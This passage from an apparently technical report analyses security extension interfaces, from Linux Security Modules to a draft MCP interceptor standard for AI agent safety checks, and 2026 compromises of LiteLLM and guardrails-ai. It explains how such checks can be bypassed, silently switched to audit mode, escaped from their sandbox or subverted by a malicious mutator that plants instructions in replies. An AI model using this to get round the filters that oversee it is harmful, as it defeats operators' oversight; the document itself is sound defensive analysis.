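But the verifier tracks the starting point and the length separately. It records only that each is between 0 and 800, so it calculates that the second write could reach position 1,600 and rejects the program. Developers then have to rewrite correct code until the verifier accepts it. *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex* (2025) adds that the verifier has bugs, which differ between kernel versions. One bug made it reject a correct program from Cilium, a widely used networking project.

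The opposite mistake, accepting an unsafe program, is more dangerous. *Heimdall* (2026), which describes a tool for converting BPF programs to Rust, lists nine classes of bug that can get past the verifier. Some match catalogued flaws in the verifier that break its guarantee of memory safety. The tool also found nine bugs in real BPF programs, eight of which the developers had acknowledged and fixed. In the worst case, a program leaked about 4 kilobytes of neighbouring kernel memory for every filename it handled, because the verifier could check that the destination was large enough but could not determine where the filename ended.

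Some researchers have proposed letting developers submit a mathematical proof that a program rejected by the standard verifier is safe. The kernel would then need only a small separate program to check the proof. Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in one proposed checker and showed that forged proofs could get unsafe programs accepted. They wrote a replacement that is 1.3 times as fast, with computer-checked proofs that it accepts only valid arguments. Their guarantee still depends on other components, including the verifier that generates the conditions to be proved and the compiler that builds the checker.

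### The framework in 2025 and 2026

In March 2026 the security company Qualys announced nine vulnerabilities in AppArmor, which Ubuntu, Debian and SUSE turn on by default. *CrackArmor* (Abbasi, 2026) reports that the flaws dated from 2017 and affected more than 12.6 million business systems. An ordinary user could get a more privileged program to change AppArmor's policies. The user could then remove a service's protection, block legitimate remote logins or, using other flaws in the set, take full control of the machine. Ubuntu released updates in response, which it describes in *AppArmor vulnerability fixes available*.

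Abbasi stresses that the fault was in AppArmor's code, not in its security model. The restrictive hooks worked as designed, but they limit only the answers a module can give. They don't protect against bugs in the module's own code, which runs in the kernel. The power to deny can also cause serious harm by itself, as the blocked logins show. AppArmor had been part of the official source code since 2010, so public review had not prevented the flaws or found them quickly.

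Developers have also argued about how to control BPF programs. Linux 6.18 added support for signed programs, but Alden (2025), in *BPF signing LSM hook change rejected*, reports that not everyone was satisfied. Boscaccy, Bottomley and Moore proposed a security module called Hornet to verify the signatures, and had reached a sixth version of their patches by April 2026. One of the patches, *lsm: framework for BPF integrity verification*, added a hook that no module in the set yet used. A reviewer objected in March that this broke a newer LSM policy that anyone proposing a hook must also supply code that uses it.

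In June the dispute extended to who controls where a hook goes. Paul Moore opposed moving the hook that the kernel calls when somebody loads a BPF program. Alexei Starovoitov (2026) replied that Moore had no right to approve or refuse the move as long as behaviour did not change for security modules, and said the BPF developers would go ahead. The studies of 2002 showed how easily a check in slightly the wrong place can fail, so the dispute concerns security as well as control of the code.

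Run-time loading has also brought back an old problem, because security code loaded this way is much easier to remove than a module compiled into the kernel. *Securing BPF LSMs against tampering* summarises a 2026 conference talk in which Christian Brauner described the limitations of using BPF for security. He wanted a way to stop anyone removing BPF security programs or altering their private data, so that systemd, which manages services on most Linux computers, could rely on them.

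### Does LSM count against the argument?

LSM probably made Linux's security code safer than a collection of private patches would have. It gave developers one set of hooks to examine, and researchers found mistakes in those hooks that would have undermined any module relying on them. This is good evidence against the claim that standardising an interface necessarily makes security worse. However, none of these studies compared the number of vulnerabilities in the old patches with the number in the modules that replaced them, so they don't measure the improvement.

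LSM's maintainers kept the common hooks but stopped outsiders from loading ordinary modules, then readmitted outside code only in a form that the kernel could check first. LSM therefore also doesn't show that an interface can safely accept code from anyone. An AI standard that let any supplier attach a component without similar controls would more closely resemble LSM before 2007.

Restrictive hooks seem well worth copying. They could protect an AI system better than they protect Linux if the add-on ran on a separate server, where a bug in its code would not directly expose the host's memory. Validators in the draft MCP extension, which check messages without changing them, could play a similar role. But a dishonest supplier could still copy the messages its validator checks.

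*Language Model Security Modules* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) adapts LSM's design to AI. The system lets an operator attach detectors that read a language model's internal activity as it writes, and holds back the text until the required checks have finished. If the evidence for a check is missing, the system refuses the request. With one set of detectors, the share of harmful requests that succeeded on a standard test fell from 39.4 to 3.3 per cent, while wrongly refused requests on another test rose from 0.8 to 3.1 per cent. The model kept at least 96 per cent of its normal speed.

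The researchers also faced a version of the hook-placement problem. AI servers process many users' requests together, and a request's position in the group can change while the model is answering it. When the researchers removed the safeguards that kept each detector's evidence matched to the right request, the server released 878 responses that the same policy would otherwise have refused.

Zhang and colleagues note that an AI server lacks a kernel's isolation and resistance to tampering. They therefore assume that nobody has compromised the detectors or anything else the operator installs. An operator buying detectors from outside suppliers would need evidence for that assumption.

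## MCP interceptors: a draft standard for attaching safety checks to AI agents

An AI application that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP) runs a client, which sends requests to servers. Each server offers tools, such as a payment system or a document search. Any supplier can write a server, but the protocol has no standard way to attach a filter that checks the messages between client and server. In November 2025, Sambhav Kothari of Bloomberg, the financial data company, proposed adding such a standard.

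The proposal, SEP-1763 (Specification Enhancement Proposal 1763), defines interceptors, which are components that an AI system calls at set points to check or change a message. The situation is much like that of Linux in 2001, when several security projects each maintained their own patches.

### Why every filter attaches differently

Kurt Degiorgio and Cannis Chan of Bloomberg presented the proposal at a conference in April 2026. Their *Interceptors for MCP* (2026) cites Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, Claude Code Hooks and OpenAI Guardrails as existing private versions of the idea. Other companies put their filters in a gateway, a server through which an organisation routes its traffic to AI models and tools. Model Context Protocol's *Interceptors Charter*, which established a working group on 21 April 2026, states that most of these arrangements cannot be reused or made to work together. With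 a common interface, suppliers would have to write fewer connectors.

Bloomberg's needs explain much of the design. In January 2026 it launched ASKB, an AI system that answers questions from users of its financial terminal. AAIF's *Building Trust Into the Protocol*, a summary of a talk by Bloomberg's Ania Musial, lists the risks the company wanted to control, including disclosing non-public information, giving unauthorised financial advice and inventing explanations for market movements. Bloomberg wanted to apply the same controls wherever data moved between tools.

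Some of its interceptors are not safety checks. One rejects an answer if the source it cites does not exist, another checks the formatting of a table, and a third adds earnings dates and recent news to a user's question. To support the third, the interface has to let an outside component rewrite what the model reads, which is far more power than a filter needs to block a message.

### The proposal's status in late 2026

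The proposal is still a draft. Degiorgio's *Updated SEP* (2026) describes a substantial rewrite from April 2026. MCP Hangar's *ADR-005* (2026), a design note from a project building a compatible product, reports that the original proposal was closed on 22 April in favour of a refined version, which was still open on 1 May. At the end of November, the Model Context Protocol's index of accepted and final proposals did not include interceptors.

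The interceptor proposal may take some time to be adopted. The protocol's roadmap, updated on 16 November, lists five priority areas, and none of them includes interceptors (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Proposals outside these areas face a longer wait and need a stronger justification. The next release is due on 30 March 2027, and its contents must be final by mid-January.

Interceptors could still become official as an optional extension between releases. The project expected to add a file transfer extension this way and hoped to make it stable by the end of 2026. Model Context Protocol's *SEP Guidelines* require a working group's support and a working prototype before a proposal can be accepted. Interceptors have a working group, which has been writing implementations in Go and C#.

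Despite the slow progress, Model Context Protocol's Security Interest Group, which directs security problems to the right working group, calls interceptors "the primary enforcement point for runtime security decisions". Companies have started building on the draft. WorkOS's *MCP interceptors* (2026) describes several systems that developers already run on this pattern, although it warns readers to treat the design as unstable.

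A major revision of MCP on 28 July 2026 has already made parts of the draft out of date. Previously, a client and server began with a handshake in which each declared the features it supported, and the draft used this handshake to declare support for interceptors. The revision removed the handshake and put the relevant information in each request, so the draft needs another way to declare that support. The project also deprecated sampling, which lets a server request text from the client's model, and roots, which lets a server request a list of the folders it may use. Interceptors were supposed to check the messages of both features.

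The revision may make interceptors more useful. *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* (Kale, 2026), written by a developer of agent systems, argues that a gateway now has to inspect every call because there is no longer a session whose start it can check. The host depends on its filters each time the gateway inspects a call.

### Validators, mutators and the events they attach to

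The rewritten draft has two kinds of interceptor. A validator receives a message and returns a decision. A mutator receives a message and returns a version of it, which may be changed. Degiorgio and Chan write this as

V: (P, T) → D

M: (P, T) → P′

where *P* is the content of the message, *T* is the point at which the interceptor runs, *D* is the decision and *P′* is the new content. A validator that finds a social security number can block the message, whereas a mutator can replace the number with a placeholder and let the rest through.

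The point *T* consists of an event and a phase. An event might be a request to call a tool, read a document or ask the user for information. The phase specifies whether the interceptor runs on the request, the response or both. An interceptor can also subscribe to every event. The draft covers calls to a language model as well as MCP's own messages, and developers can define further events.

Developers disagree about which event an interceptor should act on to restrict tools. It can check each call and block the bad ones, or it can remove forbidden tools from the list that a server offers the model. WorkOS reports that some developers prefer the second approach because nobody can trick the model into calling a tool that isn't on its list. But only a check on the call itself can consider details such as the size of a refund, so an operator could sensibly use both.

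A host finds interceptors by requesting a list from a server, and it runs one by sending it a message. The original proposal also had a command that ran all the relevant interceptors in the right order. Degiorgio's rewrite removed this command from the protocol and left the job to client-side software libraries. The client has to find, sort and run the interceptors, then combine the results. If it leaves one out, the server on the other side may not detect the omission.

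### The order of checks

When a host sends a message, mutators run first and validators check the result. When it receives one, validators check the message before mutators prepare it for use. Validators on either side therefore examine every message next to the trust boundary between client and server.

Validators can run at the same time because none changes the message. Each mutator works on the previous one's output, so mutators must run one at a time. Every mutator has a priority number, and lower numbers run first. A mutator can have separate numbers for outgoing and incoming messages. For example, if one mutator redacts personal details and another compresses messages, redaction has to run before compression on outgoing messages and after decompression on incoming ones, because it needs readable text.

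WorkOS explains that the draft suggests ranges for these numbers, with security checks near the low end and additions such as extra context higher up. Nothing enforces the ranges. A supplier might choose an unsuitable number by mistake, or a very low one so that its product receives every message unaltered. A host should check the number before relying on it.

### Audit mode

Both kinds of interceptor can run in audit mode. In this mode, a validator records the messages it would have blocked but doesn't block them, and a mutator computes its changes without applying them. Microsoft's 2026 driver policy has a similar evaluation mode.

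The original proposal had a third kind of interceptor for logging. Peder Holdgaard Pedersen of Saxo Bank, another leader of the working group, wanted to keep it. He argued that people expect a validator's result to matter, so a validator whose result the host ignores would be confusing. Degiorgio replied that an established standard, OpenTelemetry, already covers that sort of monitoring. Audit mode also lets an operator try out a check on real traffic and then start enforcing it by changing one setting.

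This is convenient for testing new filters, but the setting needs protection. If someone changed it back, the filter would appear to run normally but would log violations instead of blocking them.

### A refund with three interceptors

For example, a shop whose AI agent can issue refunds might install a mutator that redacts personal details, a validator that limits refunds to $100, and a logger, which is a validator in audit mode. All three would run on the shop's side and apply to both requests and responses.

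1. A customer asks for a $40 refund. The model prepares a request to the payment tool and includes the customer's phone number in a note.
2. The host passes the request to the redactor, which replaces the phone number with a placeholder.
3. The host sends the redacted request to the validator and the logger at the same time. The validator approves the amount, and the logger saves a copy.
4. The host sends the request to the payment server, which may run its own interceptors before issuing the refund.
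5. The server's reply confirms the refund and includes the customer's home address. The validator and the logger receive this reply first.
6. The redactor removes the address, and the model reads what is left.

The log now contains the customer's address but not the phone number, because the redactor ran before the logger on the outgoing request and after it on the incoming reply. A shop that installed a redactor to keep personal details out of its records might not expect this. To keep the address out of the log, it would need a logger that does its own redaction or a payment server that removes the address before replying.

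The log also lacks the model's original request, so an investigator could not use it to tell whether the model or the redactor introduced a mistake.

### The cost of failing closed

If the validator crashes in step 3, the host blocks the refund request, because the draft requires interceptors to fail closed by default. An interceptor can instead be set to fail open, which lets messages through without its approval. The logger in the draft's example is set this way so that a fault in it does not stop the service.

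Failing closed becomes expensive as checks accumulate. Suppose a message has to pass five required checks, each of which is available 99.9 per cent of the time, and they fail independently. The chance that all five are working is

0.999⁵ ≈ 0.995

The host therefore blocks about 0.5 per cent of messages because a check is unavailable. If messages arrive evenly through the day, this is equivalent to

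(1 − 0.999⁵) × 1,440 minutes ≈ 7.2 minutes of lost service a day

The loss could come as a single outage of about three and a half hours each month rather than in small daily amounts. With ten checks, the average loss would be about 14 minutes a day. To bring the total loss for five checks back to 0.1 per cent, each would have to be available about 99.98 per cent of the time.

The result depends on the assumption that the checks fail independently. If all five run on one server and fail only when that server does, the host blocks 0.1 per cent of messages, equivalent to less than a minute and a half of downtime a day. Putting the checks together reduces downtime from server failures, but one break-in could then affect all of them.

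Some developers consider it essential that safety checks fail closed, meaning that the system refuses any request it cannot evaluate. WorkOS describes this as the position of a developer who runs a system for enforcing policies on AI agents, and others in the discussion agreed. On this view, a system that fails open but keeps producing logs may be worse than having no checks, because the logs make it look as if the checks are working.

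That seems right for a check on payments, where a blocked refund can wait a few minutes. It is less convincing for a check on tone or formatting, since few operators would want to stop serving customers because a formatting tool had crashed. The draft allows a different choice for each interceptor, but the choice is part of the description that the interceptor gives to the host. It would be safest for the operator to set it, because a supplier could prefer failing open to avoid complaints about outages. Letting the supplier set it would repeat Linux's mistake of letting some PCI Express devices exempt themselves from the IOMMU's checks.

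### The draft's threat model

The draft identifies five threats: a malicious interceptor, messages that bypass the checks, leaks of the data that interceptors read, overload, and an interceptor that gains more privileges than it should have.

An interceptor might be malicious from the start, or an attacker might compromise an honest supplier, as happened in 2026 to LiteLLM, a widely used AI gateway. A malicious validator can copy messages, block them or approve ones it should refuse. A malicious mutator can also rewrite them. The draft provides some protection for outgoing messages by running validators after mutators. If a malicious mutator raised the refund from $40 to $4,000, the shop's validator would check the new amount and block it.

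Incoming messages don't have this protection. Mutators run last, so nothing in the standard order checks their changes before the model reads the result. A malicious mutator could add false information or instructions to the payment system's reply. A host could reduce this risk by running its validators again after the mutators, though this would add some delay.

Researchers found the same bypass problem in Linux Security Modules, where the kernel sometimes failed to call a hook. It could be more common with MCP because the extension is optional and the client runs the checks. MCP Hangar avoids relying on the client by using a sidecar, a separate program placed in the path of all the traffic. But a sidecar can check only what passes through it. In the draft file transfer extension, described on the Model Context Protocol blog in November 2026, a large file goes straight from the client to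 storage. The tool call contains details such as the file's size and type, but an interceptor on that call cannot inspect the file's contents, so the operator would need another check at the storage service.

Leaks are hard to prevent because filters have to read what they check. The shop can limit leaks by choosing which events each interceptor receives. The refund validator, for instance, doesn't need general customer enquiries, but it would receive them if it were subscribed to every event.

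Under the rule on failing closed, the host blocks everyone's messages if someone floods a required check with requests until it stops responding. The rewritten draft lets a host set a time limit for each check to avoid waiting indefinitely, but the host must still block the message when the time runs out.

The fifth threat, gaining privileges, depends mostly on where the interceptor runs. A filter inside the shop's agent might be able to use the agent's passwords. A filter on a separate server could not use them directly unless the shop had given it copies.

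### What the draft requires, recommends and postpones

As is common in internet standards, the draft uses "MUST" for requirements and "SHOULD" for recommendations that a developer can ignore for a good reason. It requires failing closed by default. It recommends sandboxing, which confines an interceptor to certain parts of the system, and least privilege, which gives each component only the access its job needs.

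A product could therefore comply with the standard while running every interceptor with full access to the host. The slow adoption of IOMMUs suggests that some products would do this. Sandboxing an interceptor adds work and can add delay, so a supplier competing on speed has a reason to skip the sandboxing.

Recommendations like these are also hard to test. MCP requires an automated test before a new feature that changes the protocol's observable behaviour can become final. Such a test could confirm that a host blocks a message when a validator times out, but it could not easily show whether the operator had given the validator too much access.

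The draft reserves a place for a signature on a validator's result but leaves its use for a later version. A server could use the signature to confirm that the client ran a check. For now, the server has to trust the client or repeat the check. WorkOS reports that developers have already built their own versions, including one in which the agent signs each request and the server signs its reply.

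These signatures would make it harder to bypass a check and then lie about it. They would have the same limits as driver signatures, since a badly written or compromised validator can still sign a bad decision.

### Interceptors in the host's trust domain

The draft states that interceptors run within the host's trust domain, meaning the host treats them as part of itself. Under the charter, interceptors could run inside the host's own process, in a sidecar next to it, or as a remote service, and being within the host's trust domain means something different in each case.

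An interceptor that runs inside the host's process is much like a driver in the kernel. It can normally read the same memory and use the same passwords as the rest of the program, and if it crashes, it may bring down the whole application.

A remote service run by another company, by contrast, only answers messages from the host and has no direct access to the host's memory. The two are technically separate, so an operator who treats them as one trust domain is choosing to believe the service's answers and let it read the messages. The operator may have good grounds for that choice, such as a contract or an independent audit, but the protocol doesn't provide them.

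A sidecar falls between these. It is a separate program that the operator usually controls, but an outside supplier may have written it and may update it.

The statement makes sense as a limit on scope, since the proposal is meant to standardise how interceptors work and leave the choice of suppliers to operators. Still, someone writing an MCP client could trust a mutator as readily as driver developers once trusted hardware, and accept its output without checking its format.

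The draft would be safer if it treated the connection to an outside interceptor as a second trust boundary. The host could then check that a redactor had only removed text, or that it had left the refund amount unchanged. These checks are simple for a narrow task like redaction but much harder for a mutator that adds background information, because the host can't easily tell whether the addition is appropriate.

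### Kubernetes admission controllers

The draft cites Kubernetes admission controllers as a precedent. Kubernetes is a system for running programs across a group of computers. Administrators and programs make changes by sending requests to a central server. Once the server has confirmed who sent a request and that they are allowed to make it, admission controllers can change or reject it.

Some admission controllers are built in, and others are outside services that the server contacts. A company might use one to add standard settings to every new program and another to reject any program that asks for full control of the computer it runs on. Kubernetes first runs the controllers that make changes and then the ones that validate, so a validator sees the final version of the request. MCP's draft uses this order for outgoing messages but reverses it for incoming ones.

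Kubernetes also lets administrators set each outside controller to fail open or fail closed. Early versions of the feature failed open by default, but the stable version fails closed, as the MCP draft does. The administrator has the final say because these settings are in the cluster's configuration, not in the controller's responses.

MCP's designers will probably face a problem that has already appeared in Kubernetes. A controller that checks every new program often runs in the same cluster as those programs. If it stops, Kubernetes tries to start a replacement, but the replacement needs the controller's approval. If the controller is set to fail closed, so that requests are blocked when it doesn't respond, the cluster can reach a state where no new programs can start, including the replacement. The Kubernetes documentation advises administrators to exempt the controller's own programs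 from its checks. Kubernetes also lets administrators change the configuration of these controllers without approval from any outside controller, so they can always remove a broken one.

An operator who uses an AI agent to manage servers could face a similar problem. If a required interceptor failed, it would block the agent's attempts to repair it. The operator would need access that did not depend on the interceptor.

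Since 2024 Kubernetes has had a stable alternative for simple checks. An administrator writes a short rule, and the central server evaluates it without contacting another service, so one fewer component can fail or be attacked. This approach suits a limit on refunds better than a filter that needs its own language model.

### The ingress-nginx flaw of March 2025

On 24 March 2025 the Kubernetes project disclosed a critical flaw, CVE-2025-1974, in the admission controller of ingress-nginx. Ingress-nginx directs web traffic from outside a cluster to the right program inside it. Its admission controller checks new routing rules, because a faulty rule could disrupt traffic for everyone. An attacker could exploit the flaw in this safety check to take over the cluster.

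The flaw's severity score was 9.8 out of 10. An attacker needed no password, only the ability to reach the controller over the cluster's internal network. In many clusters, every program could reach it, so breaking into one unimportant program could lead to control of everything else.

The potential damage was so great because the controller could, by default, read all the passwords and keys that Kubernetes stored for the cluster. The controller handled web traffic and needed some of these to set up encrypted connections. Checking a routing rule required far less access, but the admission check was part of the same program and ran with all its privileges.

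According to the Kubernetes project, more than 40 per cent of clusters used ingress-nginx. Wiz, the security company that found the flaw, estimated that about 43 per cent of cloud environments were vulnerable. It also found more than 6,500 clusters whose admission controllers were reachable from the public internet, where an attacker would not need to break into another program first.

The project released corrected versions on the day of the announcement. Until they were updated, clusters were safer with the admission check off, so administrators who could not update immediately were told to disable it. They were also told to turn it back on after updating, because it prevented mistakes.

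This is stronger evidence for the argument about expansion cards than the CrowdStrike outage is, because the flaw gave an attacker a way in that would not have existed without the checking component. The flaw was in one controller's code, which could have been just as dangerous behind a private interface, so it doesn't show that the standard interface for admission controllers was at fault. But the interface did allow a controller to have far more access than its check required, and the MCP draft would too, as long as it only recommends least privilege.

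Ingress-nginx also had very few maintainers. In November 2025 the Kubernetes project announced that it would retire the software, explaining that for years only one or two people had been developing it, in their spare time. Maintenance was due to end in March 2026, after which existing installations would keep working but nobody would fix new flaws.

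## AI safety and security tools compromised in 2026

In 2026, researchers found that LiteLLM, a popular AI gateway, had a problem similar to the ingress-nginx flaw. It lets users write their own safety checks, and a check could run with the gateway's access to passwords and keys. Attackers also published malicious versions of LiteLLM in March and October, and of the safety library guardrails-ai in May.

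### Why attackers want a gateway

An organisation can connect its applications to LiteLLM instead of connecting each one to several AI providers. LiteLLM accepts requests in a single format and forwards them to any of more than 100 providers. Administrators also use it to set budgets, monitor usage and apply safety checks. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026), a study by the security company Wiz, reports that about a third of cloud environments contain LiteLLM.

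Suppose a company has 20 applications, each with its own API key, a password-like code that an AI provider uses to determine whom to charge. An attacker who breaks into one application gets one key. If the company moves the keys from the applications to a gateway, an administrator can cut off a compromised application without affecting the rest. But an attacker who breaks into the gateway gets all 20 keys, can read every application's messages, and may be able to use any internal tools that the gateway reaches through MCP.

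Shriki scanned 3,074 LiteLLM gateways on the public internet and found that about 295 of them (9.6 per cent) accepted the default master key or required no key. Anyone who found one of these gateways could act as its administrator.

Criminals often use stolen AI accounts to run models at the owner's expense, which security researchers call LLMjacking. Shriki wanted to know whether an attacker could do more damage, and used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to search the source code of the LiteLLM gateway for weaknesses. Some of the weaknesses found would let an attacker move from the gateway into the cloud environment around it, and two involved custom safety checks or MCP.

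### Two flaws in custom safety checks

An administrator can write a custom check for the LiteLLM gateway as a short Python program, for example to block messages that mention a confidential project. The gateway runs this program itself, so it needs a sandbox to keep a badly written or malicious check from reaching the rest of the system.

LiteLLM also has a function for trying out a check before using it, and this was the weak point in CVE-2026-40217. The sandbox searched the submitted code for forbidden terms, but Markus Vervier of the security firm X41 D-Sec found that code could get around the search. It could then do anything the gateway could. In the standard container image, a ready-made package for running the software, the gateway ran as root, the account with the most power. Vervier (2026), in *Guardrail Sandbox Escape in LiteLLM*, gives a timeline of the attempts to get this fixed:

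- On 13 February 2026, X41 found the flaw.
- On 18 February, LiteLLM acknowledged it and expected to have a fix by the end of the following week.
- On 24 March, X41 sent an urgent reminder, and an email to LiteLLM's technical contact bounced. Attackers published the first malicious LiteLLM releases that same day.
- On 8 April, the agreed period of secrecy ended and X41 published the flaw, although LiteLLM had not released a fix.

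LiteLLM eventually replaced its own sandbox with RestrictedPython, an existing tool for running limited Python code. OSV's *LiteLLM has a sandbox escape in custom-code guardrail* (2026), a public vulnerability database entry dated 11 May, gives the fixed version as 1.83.11 in its text but 1.83.10 in its version list, so 1.83.11 is the safer one to rely on.

CVE-2026-59821 was a simpler mistake. LiteLLM applied the sandbox when users tested a check, but not when they created or updated a live one. NVD's *CVE-2026-59821 Detail* (2026), the US government's entry for the flaw, appeared on 8 July and lists LiteLLM 1.82.0 as the fixed version.

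That version put live checks under the same restrictions as test checks, but X41 had escaped those restrictions in February. An operator who read only the July entry and upgraded to 1.82.0 would still have been running a version affected by CVE-2026-40217.

### Why the severity scores differ

Security organisations use a common system to score flaws out of 10, based on how hard an attack is and how much damage it can do. They disagreed about how severe both flaws were, especially CVE-2026-59821. GitHub rated it low, GitLab rated it medium and Red Hat rated it important in *CVE-2026-59821*.

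| Flaw | Who published the score | Score | Privileges the attacker needs | Damage to the gateway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-40217 | Vervier | 8.7 | Low | High |
| CVE-2026-40217 | OSV, older scoring version | 8.8 | Low | High |
| CVE-2026-40217 | OSV, newer scoring version | 7.5 | High | High |
| CVE-2026-59821 | GitHub, newer scoring version | 2.1 | High | Low |
| CVE-2026-59821 | GitLab, older scoring version | 4.7 | High | Low |
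| CVE-2026-59821 | Red Hat, older scoring version | 7.2 | High | High |

X41 and OSV disagree mainly about who could exploit CVE-2026-40217. X41 assumed that any user with a valid key could reach the test function. According to OSV's description, the default configuration requires an administrator's key, although only one of OSV's two scores reflects this.

GitLab and Red Hat used the same version of the scoring system for CVE-2026-59821 and agreed on how difficult the attack is. Their scores, 4.7 and 7.2, differ only because they estimated the damage differently. Red Hat explains that the attacker's code runs inside the gateway and can expose any secret the gateway can access.

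Red Hat's score seems closer to the real risk than the lower scores, because the gateway's job includes holding other services' keys. The lower scores have some justification, since an administrator already controls much of what the gateway does. But permission to write a safety check shouldn't let someone read every secret on the machine. The requirement for administrator rights also gave little protection on a badly configured gateway. According to OSV's *LiteLLM* (2026), the gateway could treat any caller as an administrator if nobody had set a master key.

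Attackers have exploited a different LiteLLM flaw, CVE-2026-59822, which let outsiders open MCP sessions without a valid key. Wiz saw attacks on its decoy systems, and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, added the flaw to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. The fault was in the gateway's own login code, so it would have existed even without any custom checks. LiteLLM has released a fix.

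### Keys in the logs

Custom checks could also expose credentials without an attacker. In an incident report dated 18 March 2026, LiteLLM said that the request data available to a check could include the sender's API key. If the check returned all this data with its result, LiteLLM could copy the key into its logs in readable form. Administrators with access to the spending logs and anyone with access to the organisation's monitoring system could then see it.

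LiteLLM rated the incident as high severity and fixed it, but did not know how long the problem had lasted. A filter for offensive language does not need the sender's API key, so the gateway could have removed the key before calling the filter. The draft MCP extension lists this kind of leak as a threat.

### From a security scanner to LiteLLM

In March 2026 attackers reached LiteLLM's users through Trivy, an open-source program that scans software for known vulnerabilities. Many developers run Trivy in their build pipeline, the automated steps that turn source code into a finished release. The pipeline may also hold the credentials for publishing that release. A scanner does not need those credentials to read the code.

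Akamai traces the attack to an access token stolen from the Trivy project about three weeks earlier through a badly configured workflow. On 19 March a hacking group called TeamPCP used its access to publish a malicious version of Trivy. BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* reports that the group also changed 75 of the 76 version labels on the component that runs Trivy in GitHub's build service. A developer who had chosen an older version by its label could therefore still receive the malicious code. Choosing a version by its cryptographic fingerprint would have avoided this, because a fingerprint always refers to the same code.

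On 23 March the attackers used the same infrastructure against KICS, a scanner from the security company Checkmarx, and a day later they attacked LiteLLM. According to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*, LiteLLM's pipeline installed Trivy without specifying a version, and the malicious scanner copied the token for publishing LiteLLM on PyPI, the main public library of Python packages. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) also attributes the theft of the token to Trivy.

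The attackers used the token to upload LiteLLM 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC on 24 March and 1.82.8 thirteen minutes later. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), they seem to have bypassed the normal release process and uploaded the packages directly. The malware was not in LiteLLM's public source code, so reading that code would not have revealed it.

The malicious versions searched computers for cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets, and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. NHS Digital, which handled technology for England's health service, issued an alert that the malware could run whenever Python started, even in a program that did not use LiteLLM. Some victims may not have known they had LiteLLM, because agent frameworks and MCP servers can install it automatically as one of their components.

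People who ran LiteLLM's official container image were not affected. Its developers had specified the exact version of each component, so the image did not pick up the new packages from PyPI.

Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* reports that, because of a mistake by the attackers, the malware kept launching copies of itself until it crashed a computer at FutureSearch, whose researchers then investigated. Callum McMahon reported the malware to PyPI. He used Anthropic's Claude to confirm that the package was malicious, and Willison (2026) links to the transcripts in *My minute-by-minute response to the LiteLLM malware attack*. Without the crash, the malware would probably have stayed available for longer.

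### Forty minutes or five and a half hours

Reports differ on how long the March releases were available, partly because they measure different periods. PyPI can quarantine a package, which blocks installation during an investigation, and delete it later.

Dholakia and Jaff (2026) say in *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's written account of a public meeting, that PyPI quarantined the packages after about 40 minutes and that the packages were gone by 16:00 UTC. Xygeni's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* gives a figure of about five and a half hours, measured from upload to deletion.

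This doesn't explain everything. LiteLLM's figure of forty minutes after the first upload would put the quarantine at 11:19, but Integrity360 puts FutureSearch's discovery at 11:48. NHS Digital's alert puts the quarantine at 13:38, almost exactly three hours after the upload. The two quarantine times can't both be right, and the later one fits the reported discovery time better.

The longer period is the better guide for anyone checking whether they were affected, because missing a stolen password could be much worse than replacing a few unnecessarily. LiteLLM advised anyone who had installed or upgraded the package through PyPI between 10:39 and 16:00 to check for exposure.

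The number of victims is also uncertain. OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026) reports that the attack affected more than 2,500 organisations and 434,000 software pipelines. These figures come from an AI-generated summary in the OECD's incident monitor, and they do not show how many of the organisations lost credentials.

### What changed after March

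LiteLLM released a clean version, 1.83.0, on 30 March. It had built a new pipeline with isolated environments and a clearer separation between building and publishing, and it began signing its container images. It also brought in Google's Mandiant team to help investigate and Veria Labs to audit the gateway. It started paying outside researchers for reports of serious flaws.

TeamPCP also compromised the Python package of Telnyx, a communications company. Akamai reports that Telnyx responded by adopting PyPI's Trusted Publishing. This system gives a project's pipeline short-lived permission to publish when needed, so there is no long-lived token for a malicious scanner to copy.

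### The guardrails-ai release

guardrails-ai is a library of checks for what goes into and comes out of a language model. A developer might use it to stop a chatbot from revealing personal details. As a Python library, it normally runs inside the application that it checks, with access to the same files and keys.

In May 2026 an attacker used an employee's stolen token to publish a malicious release of guardrails-ai, which was discovered after about two hours. The token let the attacker deliver new code to everyone who installed the latest version, without needing to find a flaw in the library's checks.

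The release was part of a larger campaign. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that researchers at Aikido Security discovered the campaign on 11 May and that it included malicious versions of more than 170 packages on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript, and two on PyPI. One of the PyPI packages was version 2.4.6 of mistralai, a library for using Mistral AI's models. LiteLLM was not affected because it contacted Mistral's service directly and did not install this library.

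Some other packages in the campaign carried valid build attestations, which are signed records of where a package came from, including the source code and pipeline that produced it. An attestation requirement can expose a package uploaded directly with a stolen token, as in LiteLLM's March compromise, provided that users reject packages without an attestation. It is much less useful if the attacker gets the project's real pipeline to build the malware, because the malicious package then has an accurate attestation.

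### LiteLLM's second compromise

LiteLLM's improvements after March did not prevent another attack in October. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the October attack to 27 May, when somebody accidentally published the master key to an internal system for running AI agents. The company noticed quickly, removed the key from public view and listed it for revocation, but never revoked it.

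The system's agents needed only limited access to GitHub, where the company keeps its code, to propose changes to LiteLLM's code. But the system held a token belonging to the owner of the company's whole GitHub account. On 10 October an attacker used the exposed key to get into the system and took this token, gaining control of all the company's code. The attacker later obtained two engineers' tokens.

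A new release normally needed approval from an account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. That week the company had relaxed the rule to release more often, so any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker had tokens for two engineers. Jensen and Wang point out that the owner's token would have let the attacker remove the stricter rule anyway. The device would have been a stronger safeguard if nobody could switch off the requirement from an ordinary GitHub account.

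The malicious version, 1.107.0, appeared at about 11:40 UTC on 21 October. LiteLLM noticed shortly before 13:00 and had the PyPI release frozen by 13:23. Removing the container images took almost another hour because the company had to wake the people who could do it. In March, pinned component versions had protected users of the official image, but this time the image itself was malicious.

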